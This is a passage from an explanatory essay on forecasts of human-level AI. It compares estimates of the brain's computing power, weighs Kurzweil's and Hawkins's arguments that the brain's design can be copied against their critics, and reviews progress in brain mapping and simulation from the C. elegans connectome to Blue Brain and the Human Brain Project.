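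Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> is of this kind and seems to include a generous margin. Carlsmith traces two of the calculations in the 2005 book. One scales up a model of how the brain locates sounds and gives 10<sup>14</sup>. The other starts from a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that took 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, and gives 10<sup>15</sup>. In his 2012 book, Kurzweil used a third method and estimated 10<sup>14</sup>.

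### Limits from energy and communication

The minimum energy for erasing a bit (the Landauer limit) also suggests a maximum for the computing power of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could reach at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The maximum drops to 10<sup>21</sup> if each operation uses 8-bit numbers, and to 10<sup>19</sup> if the computer multiplies the way present chips do.

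The brain might do something that erases few bits but takes many FLOP to imitate, so this limit is not a strict ceiling on what a computer would need. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed it. Several experts were confident that the requirement is far below the limit, and he cites an estimate that neurons and synapses use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the theoretical minimum energy.

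Carlsmith's last method uses the rate at which the brain moves information. AI Impacts estimated that the brain passes 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> spikes through its synapses each second. Eight supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each comparable step of communication, which led AI Impacts to an estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. A comparison with a single Nvidia V100 chip, by the researcher Paul Christiano, suggests 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate, and both assume that the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as the machines.

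Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is necessary. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), a sceptical paper, treats 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> as the range on which Carlsmith's four methods converge. That overstates how much computing power he thinks is needed, because his preferred range starts a hundred times lower and he finds the arguments for smaller numbers stronger than those for larger ones.

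### How much detail to copy

The largest figures come from people who want to copy a particular brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain does. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for building one, with a separate estimate for each level of detail. Carlsmith reports these estimates as 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons, 10<sup>18</sup> for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10<sup>25</sup> for a model that includes the brain's metabolism, and 10<sup>43</sup> for the random behaviour of single molecules. He thinks the spiking-network figure should be higher, because the roadmap's own method gives 10<sup>19</sup> by his numbers.

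Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across that range, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists.

The most detailed recent revision is *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), which estimates the computing power needed for two kinds of model. In the simpler one, neurons add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five linked sections, models the electrical channels in each, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken temporarily. The online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s and a mouse-scale one 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>.

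This is far above Carlsmith's preferred range, largely because such simulations typically update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. Updating 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses that often takes 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, even at one operation per update. Carlsmith counts an operation only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues say that updating only when something happens could reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, which would bring the human figure down to about 10<sup>17</sup>, the top of Carlsmith's range.

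Neither of their models gives an upper bound, because both leave out long-term learning, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons. Without long-term learning, the simulated brain could not form new memories. A realistic model of a neuron might also need hundreds of sections.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still uses 10<sup>16</sup> as its central value, with a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, but only as a unit for comparing amounts of computing. It does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

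| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s or rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by size | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Every connection, 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Functions of brain regions | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detailed behaviour of every connection | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
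| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mechanistic: signals between cells | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Functional: visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Functional: neural networks modelling the retina | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
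| Carlsmith, 2020 | Energy limit | 10<sup>19</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Communication | 10<sup>14</sup> or less, to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Simulation with constant updates | 10<sup>19</sup> |

Neuroscientists can't yet choose between these figures. They have no reliable way to measure how a neuron in a living, behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs, so they can't test which simplified models are good enough. Carlsmith found that experts' answers depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some trusted simple models until shown that more detail was needed, while others assumed that all the biological detail mattered until shown otherwise.

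### How far a wrong target moves the date

Kurzweil claimed in 2001 that even if estimates of the brain's computing power were wrong by orders of magnitude, his prediction would shift by only "a relatively small number of years". If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every *d* years, multiplying the requirement by *R* delays the date by *d* × log<sub>2</sub>*R* years. Moving from Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> to the 10<sup>19</sup> needed for a detailed simulation multiplies the requirement by 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. The delay is about 17 years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, about 42 years if it doubles every two and a half years, and about 29 years if it grows 49% a year, as it has for recent AI chips.

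The next table shows when $1,000 would buy each target level of computing power. The last two columns start from the 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> 8-bit operations per second that $1,000 buys in October 2026 on Epoch's trend.

| Target per second | Kurzweil's formula | 49% growth a year | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2017 | reached about 2024 | reached about 2024 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2020 | 2030 | 2032 |
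| 10<sup>16</sup> | 2023 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 2026 | 2042 | 2049 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 2032 | 2053 | 2065 |

Kurzweil's claim is reasonable if the estimate is off by a factor of ten or a hundred, because by his formula each factor of ten adds about three years. It is much weaker across the whole range of serious estimates. Even by his formula, going from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> takes 15 years, and his forecast of when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain was only 22 years ahead. Without the acceleration he expected, the delay roughly doubles. Moravec expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, and by his own low estimate of the power needed, he was right.

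The first human-level machine could cost far more than $1,000, however, so that threshold matters less than it seems. At October 2026 prices, chips with a combined peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> would cost about $4,200, 10<sup>19</sup> about $42 million, and 10<sup>21</sup> about $4.2 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. On Carlsmith's odds, the speed needed to *run* a human-level program is probably available already. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power mostly affects how soon such programs could become cheap enough to run in large numbers.

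The hardware also needs enough memory. Moravec observed in 1998 that computers' memory had always grown in step with their speed, but it has since fallen behind. Zanichelli and colleagues find that speed rose about 42,400-fold from Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 to El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, while memory rose only 540-fold. They name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. A price per FLOP/s leaves out both, so it makes the hardware look readier than it is.

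### Running a program and finding one

Every figure above is an estimate of the computing needed to run a program that does what the brain does, once such a program exists. Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one. A better design might need far fewer bricks, and a program that works differently from the brain might likewise match it with less computing.

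The brain's speed also doesn't directly measure how hard it is to find the right program. Engineers now find programs mostly by training neural networks. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training. A laboratory could therefore have a computer fast enough to run a human-level program but lack the computing power, data or method to produce one.

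Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware was only part of the problem. Moravec expected factories to train robot software on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer in each robot, then copy the trained software into every robot. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that without the right software, a computer as fast as the brain would be just "an extremely fast calculator".

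Copying the brain, as Kurzweil proposed, would require its own computational search. Before running an emulation, researchers would have to adjust the model until its behaviour matched measurements from real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues leave this computation out of their estimate of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s because the amount needed varies too much with the model, the data and the fitting method for them to give a reliable figure.

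## The argument that the brain's design can be copied

Kurzweil's solution to the problem of finding the right program is to reverse-engineer the brain, which means extracting its working principles and building machines on them. His case that this will happen in time to use the hardware comes down to four claims:

1. Brain scanning improves exponentially.
2. Working models of each brain region follow soon after the data.
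3. The brain's design is compact, because a fairly small genome gives rise to it.
4. The neocortex repeats one kind of unit many times, so most of the work lies in understanding that unit.

The claims about scanning and modelling concern how fast researchers are progressing, and the claims about compactness and repetition concern how much work remains. A forecaster needs to estimate both to predict a date.

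Kurzweil argued that knowledge of how the brain works was growing exponentially, though he did not expect one simple breakthrough to explain it. He also argued that scientists already understood more of the brain's principles than most people realised. His best examples were working models of particular regions, including the sound-locating circuits and the cerebellum. He also used these models to estimate the brain's computing power.

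### What the size of the genome shows

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to record, which makes the genome 6 billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes by Kurzweil's count. He estimates that compressing it without losing any information would reduce this to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain and converts it to about a million lines of code.

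Lossless compression probably could not shrink the human genome to 50 million bytes, since programs written to compress DNA typically save only about a fifth of the space. The figure is more defensible as an estimate of how much of the genome matters. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves around 8% of the human sequence, or about 60 million bytes.

In August 2010, after press reports that Kurzweil expected a reverse-engineered brain within a decade, the biologist PZ Myers attacked the whole line of reasoning in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the genome holds molecular tools and rules for when cells use them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would shrink to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps to control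 cell growth by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another. Nobody could deduce that from its sequence, and biologists discovered it by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others.

Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades and that he had never proposed the genome as a way to reverse-engineer the brain. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought an equivalent system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, however complicated the route from genome to brain.

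In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that the size of a seed doesn't limit a process that keeps adding information. By the same logic, he wrote, someone could count the transistors in an Intel processor and announce how little information it takes to create every operating system, every computer game and Microsoft Word.

Each of them is right about part of this. A standard measure of the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, written *K*. Suppose a brain *B* develops from a genome *G* by means of the cell's machinery and chemistry *M*, with input *E* from the environment, chance events included. Then

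*K*(*B*) ≤ *K*(*G*) + *K*(*M*) + *K*(*E*) + a small constant

Kurzweil is right that development can't produce unlimited design information from a small genome, however intricate the result looks. But his 50 million bytes cover only *K*(*G*). An embryo already has its chemistry and surroundings, but a programmer who wanted to grow a brain from the genome would have to supply both. That was hopeless in 2010, and Myers listed protein folding among the unsolved first steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, but much of what a protein does in a living cell remains unexplained even when its shape is known.

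In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2010) objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs both eyes, the motor system needs to work against gravity and the language areas need to hear language. Kurzweil could fairly reply that a machine could learn too. Its builders would have to supply the rules of learning and suitable experience, but not the results of learning. Novella suggested that Kurzweil may have meant to separate the brain's general design from its memories, but he doubted that the separation is clean, since experience shapes the circuits as well as what they store.

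A design's compactness is also weak evidence that it will be easy to discover. An encryption program can turn a 32-byte key into gigabytes of random-looking output, which therefore has a very short description, yet nobody who sees only the output can feasibly work back to the key. The brain isn't encrypted, so its principles may be far easier to find than a key, but the size of the genome doesn't show how much easier.

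### One unit, repeated

Kurzweil also argues that the brain is simpler than it looks because much of its structure is repeated. In his 2010 reply to Myers, he said that the cerebellum contains a module of four types of neuron, repeated about ten billion times, and that the cortex contains a more complex pattern-recognising module, repeated about a billion times. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he estimated that the cortex has about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each.

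These pattern recognisers form a hierarchy. At the bottom, one might respond to the crossbar of a capital A. It passes its result to a recogniser for the whole letter, which passes its own to recognisers for words. Signals also travel downwards. After A, P, P and L, the recogniser for "APPLE" signals to the one for E that its letter is likely, so even a smudged E is enough to trigger it. Each recogniser gives some inputs more weight than others and allows for some variation in them. Kurzweil thinks that with enough levels, the brain can get from recognising edges and strokes to recognising irony.

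Biologists mostly accept the repetition but deny that it makes the problem small. Myers agrees that the cortex has similar elements in layer after layer, but he points out that every pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex, has its own shape and connections. Novella adds that each repeat of the module has a new and meaningful pattern of links to the rest of the brain and the body. He notes that researchers had made the most progress in areas like the primary visual cortex, where a literal grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view. Nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a particular word, with its spelling, pronunciation and meaning.

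Christof Koch, chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, made a similar complaint in a review of the 2012 book. In passages reprinted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he writes that brains consist of hundreds of distinct nerve cell types, each with its own shape, signalling and active genes, and are nothing like billions of identical LEGO blocks. An Allen Institute podcast adds that even a perfect computer model of one neuron, copied 86 billion times, would not recreate a brain.

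The differences weaken Kurzweil's argument more if evolution built many of them in, because researchers must then discover each one. If experience produces most of them, a machine built from identical units could acquire its own differences by learning, as artificial neural networks do. Kurzweil says the connections also have "massive redundancy", but he gives no measurement of it.

### Hawkins and the cortical column

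Hawkins makes a bolder claim about repetition, because he thinks he knows roughly what the repeated unit computes. He starts from the work of Vernon Mountcastle, an American neuroscientist who found in the 1950s that neurons in the same vertical stack of cortex, called a cortical column, tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex performs the same basic operation. A region would handle vision, for example, only because it receives signals from the eyes. If Mountcastle was right, anyone who worked out how a single column operates would understand the core of vision, touch, language and reasoning.

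Hawkins estimates that a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns. In his Thousand Brains theory, each of them learns complete models of objects, in the following way:

1. A column receives two kinds of information: what its patch of skin or retina is sensing, and how that patch is moving.
2. It uses the movement to keep track of where the patch is on the object. This requires a reference frame, which is a set of coordinates attached to the object. Hawkins took the idea from grid cells, neurons in an older part of the brain that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal walks about. He proposes that every column contains something similar.
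3. It stores an object as a set of features at locations. For a mug, these might include a rounded edge at the top and a handle at the side.
4. To recognise an object, it keeps a list of candidates, each consisting of an object and a position *x* on it. Sensing a feature removes every candidate that lacks the feature at *x*. Moving by a distance *d* changes each remaining *x* to *x* + *d*, which gives a prediction of what the column will sense next.
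5. Columns vote. Those touching different parts of the same object compare their lists and keep what the lists have in common.

A person touching a rim with one fingertip can't tell a mug from a glass or a bowl, and has to move the finger until it finds a handle or fails to. With several fingers, one column might narrow the object down to a mug, glass or bowl, while another narrows it down to a mug or jug. Only the mug fits both, so the person can recognise it in one grasp. The theory is named after the brain's thousands of separate models of the mug, which have no central copy.

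Hawkins suggests that columns also arrange abstract concepts in reference frames, so that thinking is a kind of movement between locations. Some support comes from a brain-imaging study in which people learned to sort pictures of birds by neck and leg length. It found a signal resembling that of grid cells, as if the volunteers were moving across a map with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other. This evidence is indirect. It does not show that each column has its own grid cells, and it falls far short of showing how people follow an argument.

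### How uniform the neocortex is

The best support for Mountcastle's idea comes from rewiring experiments. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound. The animals' auditory cortex developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and the ferrets could use it to see, though less sharply than usual. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it causes them to make mistakes. The neocortex also has much the same layers and cell types throughout.

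The cortex is not the same everywhere. In monkeys and humans, the primary visual cortex has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre of surface as other areas do. The motor cortex has almost none of the layer that receives most of the sensory signals in other areas. The role of columns is also uncertain. Some squirrel monkeys have clear alternating columns for the left and right eyes in the visual cortex, while others have hardly any, with no obvious effect on how well they see.

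Hawkins can treat these differences as adjustments to a common circuit, and he may be right, but his argument needs a common algorithm, which neither the anatomy nor the rewiring experiments can establish. A ferret's auditory cortex might learn to see because all cortex runs one procedure, or because young cortex can develop any of several procedures depending on its input. Mice also have a neocortex. If their columns run the same algorithm as human ones, much of the difference between a mouse and a person lies in the number of columns and how they connect, which someone who understood a single column would still have to work out.

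Koch also criticised Kurzweil for neglecting what the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, contribute to thought. The same criticism might apply to Hawkins, whose theory is mostly about the neocortex.

### What the Thousand Brains Project has built

Hawkins's group has been turning the theory into software since 2021. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the plan. The project began at Hawkins's company, Numenta, and now belongs to a non-profit organisation. Its first working system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle, and the code is open source.

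Monty's design follows the theory closely. Sensor modules turn raw input into features at locations. Learning modules act as columns, and a common message format, the "cortical messaging protocol", lets them vote. The main learning module gives each candidate a score, which rises or falls with every observation, so one misleading reading does not eliminate the right answer.

The team tested whether Monty could identify each object in a standard collection of household objects and work out its orientation. In *Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project reports that Monty outperformed vision transformers, a widely used type of image-recognition network, while being a hundred million times more efficient. It also learned new objects without forgetting old ones, something conventional networks struggle to do. These are the developers' own results, and the task suits a system built to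 move a sensor over solid shapes. The results are good evidence that the method learns shapes efficiently, but they don't show whether the brain uses it.

Since then the work has moved towards the physical world and more complicated objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) covers a robot hackathon, an ultrasound application and models of objects made up of other objects. According to the project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), the team improved those models in early 2026 and got a prototype working with MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hawkins's aims for 2026, given in the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), were to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities.

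At *Meet Monty 2026*, a public session held by the Thousand Brains Project in December 2025, listeners asked how the team would extend Monty to abstract thought and planning, and whether it would scale. Those are still the main questions after five years. The theory that one algorithm underlies all thinking predicts that Monty's method will eventually work for language and planning as well as for objects such as mugs. If it does, the case for uniformity will be much stronger.

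### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded the institute where Koch worked, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil on the speed of brain science in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They argued that nobody could write human-level software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards it. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, they argued, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need to make progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

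Allen and Greaves added that discoveries in such fields come at irregular intervals and sometimes force scientists to rethink what they thought was settled. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists some of their examples, including the columns themselves and long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use.

Novella described much the same brake a year earlier, in a form that is easier to quantify. He accepted that research tools improve exponentially and that this helped the Human Genome Project finish early. But the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas other problems get harder as researchers make progress on them. He suggested, purely as an illustration, that each 1% improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before.

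If each further percentage point of understanding takes *k* times as much work as the last, and tools double in power every *d* years, then in the long run each point takes *d* × log<sub>2</sub>*k* years. Progress is therefore linear even though the tools improve exponentially. With Novella's *k* = 10 and tools that double every year, each point takes 3.3 years and full understanding takes more than 300. With *k* = 1.1, each point takes less than two months and full understanding takes about 14 years. The formula can produce either side's timeline, depending on *k*, which nobody has measured.

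Koch thought the brake was already strong. In his review, he accepted that data about the brain were accumulating exponentially, but judged that understanding was growing "sublinearly", which is slower than the steady pace in the formula. His evidence was that basic questions David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had raised about cortical circuits in 1962 were still unanswered fifty years later. Novella's example of diminishing returns was the accuracy of speech recognition, but this improved rapidly within a few years of his post, once engineers adopted large neural networks trained on recorded speech. They did this without a better theory of how people hear, so the improvement is stronger evidence against a brake in engineering than against one in brain science.

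In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. His main answer was that copying the brain's design doesn't require reproducing every detail of it. To build an artificial pancreas, engineers don't simulate every part of every cell. They work out what one insulin-producing cell does and apply that to the whole group. He conceded that the brain varies more than the pancreas, but argued that it also repeats its functions on a massive scale and that the genome is far too small to specify every circuit separately. Against the suggestion that software improves slowly, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

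The planning example concerns a problem that people had already defined exactly, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they can discover an unknown design. The pancreas is a better comparison. Engineers know that an artificial pancreas has to measure blood sugar and release the right amount of insulin, so they can tell which details matter and ignore most of the cell. Copying the brain is harder because nobody has an equivalent description of what most of it has to do.

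### Copying without understanding

Other defenders of the singularity deny that anyone has to understand the brain. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argues that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. With a good enough scan, an emulation would behave like the original even if no one knew why.

Allen and Greaves had also considered this argument. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone because the simulation also has to include how the parts work together. Similarly, a scan that shows where the neurons are and how they connect doesn't show how each one responds to its inputs. Emulation therefore requires knowing how the brain's parts behave, though not understanding the brain as a whole.

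An experiment on a computer chip supports both Cannon and his opponents. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

Hobbyists had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. This gave them the chip's equivalent of a connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and connections. They used this map to build a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and recorded every transistor as each game started up.

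They first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to be using at that moment, so it would be naive to conclude that the chip contains "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

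Next they counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and looked for what triggered the spikes. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond to features of an image. None of the five they examined in detail directly helped set the brightness. Averaging the activity over small areas produced rhythms that looked like brain waves and were a by-product of the computation.

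Other methods did somewhat better. Granger causality, a statistical test of which areas influence which, correctly found that the registers (the chip's small internal stores) affect the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic), but it missed some of the influence in the opposite direction. Another method reduced all the activity to six underlying patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of these methods revealed the basic cycle that any electrical engineering student learns, in which the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

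Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from the chip. Brains have many more connections per unit, and they evolved by natural selection, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Starting up a game also uses many functions at once, and a well-designed experiment would have isolated one, for example by making the chip repeat the same sum. The study still undermines the idea that models follow automatically from data, although it doesn't prove that neuroscience can't succeed. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram, complete recordings and the freedom to run any experiment on a system far simpler than a brain, and they still did not find its design with their methods.

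The same chip gives Cannon's argument some support. The simulation played *Donkey Kong* without using the methods that failed to explain the chip. The people who built the simulation knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and all the transistors were of one type. Neuroscientists have no comparable knowledge of the brain's hundreds of cell types.

Jonas and Kording also allow that someone like Hawkins could succeed. They write that if the brain is simple, a person might guess the right model and then confirm it by experiment, but that this approach may never converge if the brain isn't simple.

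### The premise that sets the date

Even if the brain's design is compact and repetitive, as Kurzweil claims, that doesn't establish when scientists will understand it. His date depends on the further claim that understanding follows soon after scanning data. Forecasters can extrapolate progress in scanning from measures such as scanner resolution or the volume of tissue mapped, but there is no agreed measure of understanding. Myers said in his second reply that Kurzweil had given no starting value for his exponential, no measure of how much scientists knew and no estimate of how much they needed to know. He said his complaint was about these omissions rather than the choice of year.

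AI Impacts makes the same criticism of Allen. Even if progress is slow and there is far to go, researchers won't necessarily miss a particular year, and the essay doesn't measure either the pace or the distance. Novella noticed that Kurzweil's goal is vague as well. Someone who promises to find the brain's "basic" principles can claim success at almost any point, and one could argue that scientists had found them by 2010. Neuroscientists don't have a clear endpoint either. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?*, one researcher thought "we will never know when we have understood the brain".

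Researchers who study artificial neural networks have the same trouble, although they can read every connection and record every signal. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes a dispute from October 2026. In 2023 a project led by Nick Cammarata at OpenAI had judged only about 2% of a language model's neurons readable. Cammarata, by now at Goodfire, estimated that in a newer model about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that this defines a single job too loosely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a real advance but points out that the two percentages don't measure the same thing. The rise from 2% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the research is nearly finished, because an unknown share of the rise came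 from a change of definition.

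## What brain mapping and simulation have achieved

Kurzweil claims that brain science advances exponentially and that working models follow soon after the data. Nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain, but counting the neurons they have mapped, recorded and simulated allows a partial test of these claims. Kurzweil expected models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. As of late 2026, there is no convincing model of a worm's nervous system, and the best model of a fly's brain is impressive but very incomplete.

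### Recording, mapping and modelling

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring and combine the two in a model. Imitating the person's behaviour is not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

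Researchers have to record neural activity in a living animal. Electrodes detect spikes with millisecond precision, but they usually reach only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when they are active, then film the glow through a microscope. This works for up to about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it is often too slow to show individual spikes. Voltage imaging is fast enough to show them, and has so far reached tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish. Researchers can also make chosen neurons respond to light, a technique called optogenetics, then switch one on to see which others react. This lets them identify causal effects, which they can't do from the correlations in passive recordings alone.

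Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map shows which neurons connect, but very little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts.

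Modellers write equations for each neuron, connect the neurons according to the map and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can then test the model on recordings they held back, or give it a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

### Forty years of the worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, the first for any animal. They had planned to trace the neurons by computer, but their machine, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they marked printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms.

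These maps haven't led to a faithful simulation of a worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its developers checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings for only five neurons. Schons, a physician who led the work on Zanichelli and colleagues' report, writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that both projects are remarkable given their funding, but that the behaviour is limited and often inaccurate.

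Progress has been slow partly because the wiring alone doesn't determine how signals travel. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the connectome would not predict, partly because worm neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Individual worms also differ by as much as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. The worm is hard to film because it twists so much that software loses track of its neurons. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons for minutes at a time.

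Simeon and colleagues tried to predict worms' neural activity without modeling the underlying biology. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted the next 20 or so time steps, each about 0.7 seconds long. To predict 180 steps, or about two minutes, they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm is the best evidence against the claim that models follow soon after data. Kurzweil could answer that a wiring diagram is only part of the data and that few people have worked on the problem. Both points are true, but they also mean that forecasters can't use progress in scanning to predict when a working model will arrive.

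### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, to simulate rodent brain tissue in biological detail on a supercomputer, without waiting for complete data on that tissue. In 2009 he told a TED audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

In 2015 Henry Markram's team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. They had no connectome of that tissue, so they measured a sample of neurons, worked out rules for how each type connects, and had software fill in the rest. The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity that other laboratories had seen in real tissue. Critics replied that it performed no task, so it was hard to tell whether the detail was right or even relevant. A later version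 had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of a rat's total.

Markram also led the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with plans to spend about €1 billion over ten years and made simulating the human brain a headline goal. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it. They objected to its management and narrow aims, and many thought scientists knew far too little to make simulating the human brain worthwhile. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and shifted towards brain atlases, shared data and software tools. It ended in 2023 without a working model of a human brain.

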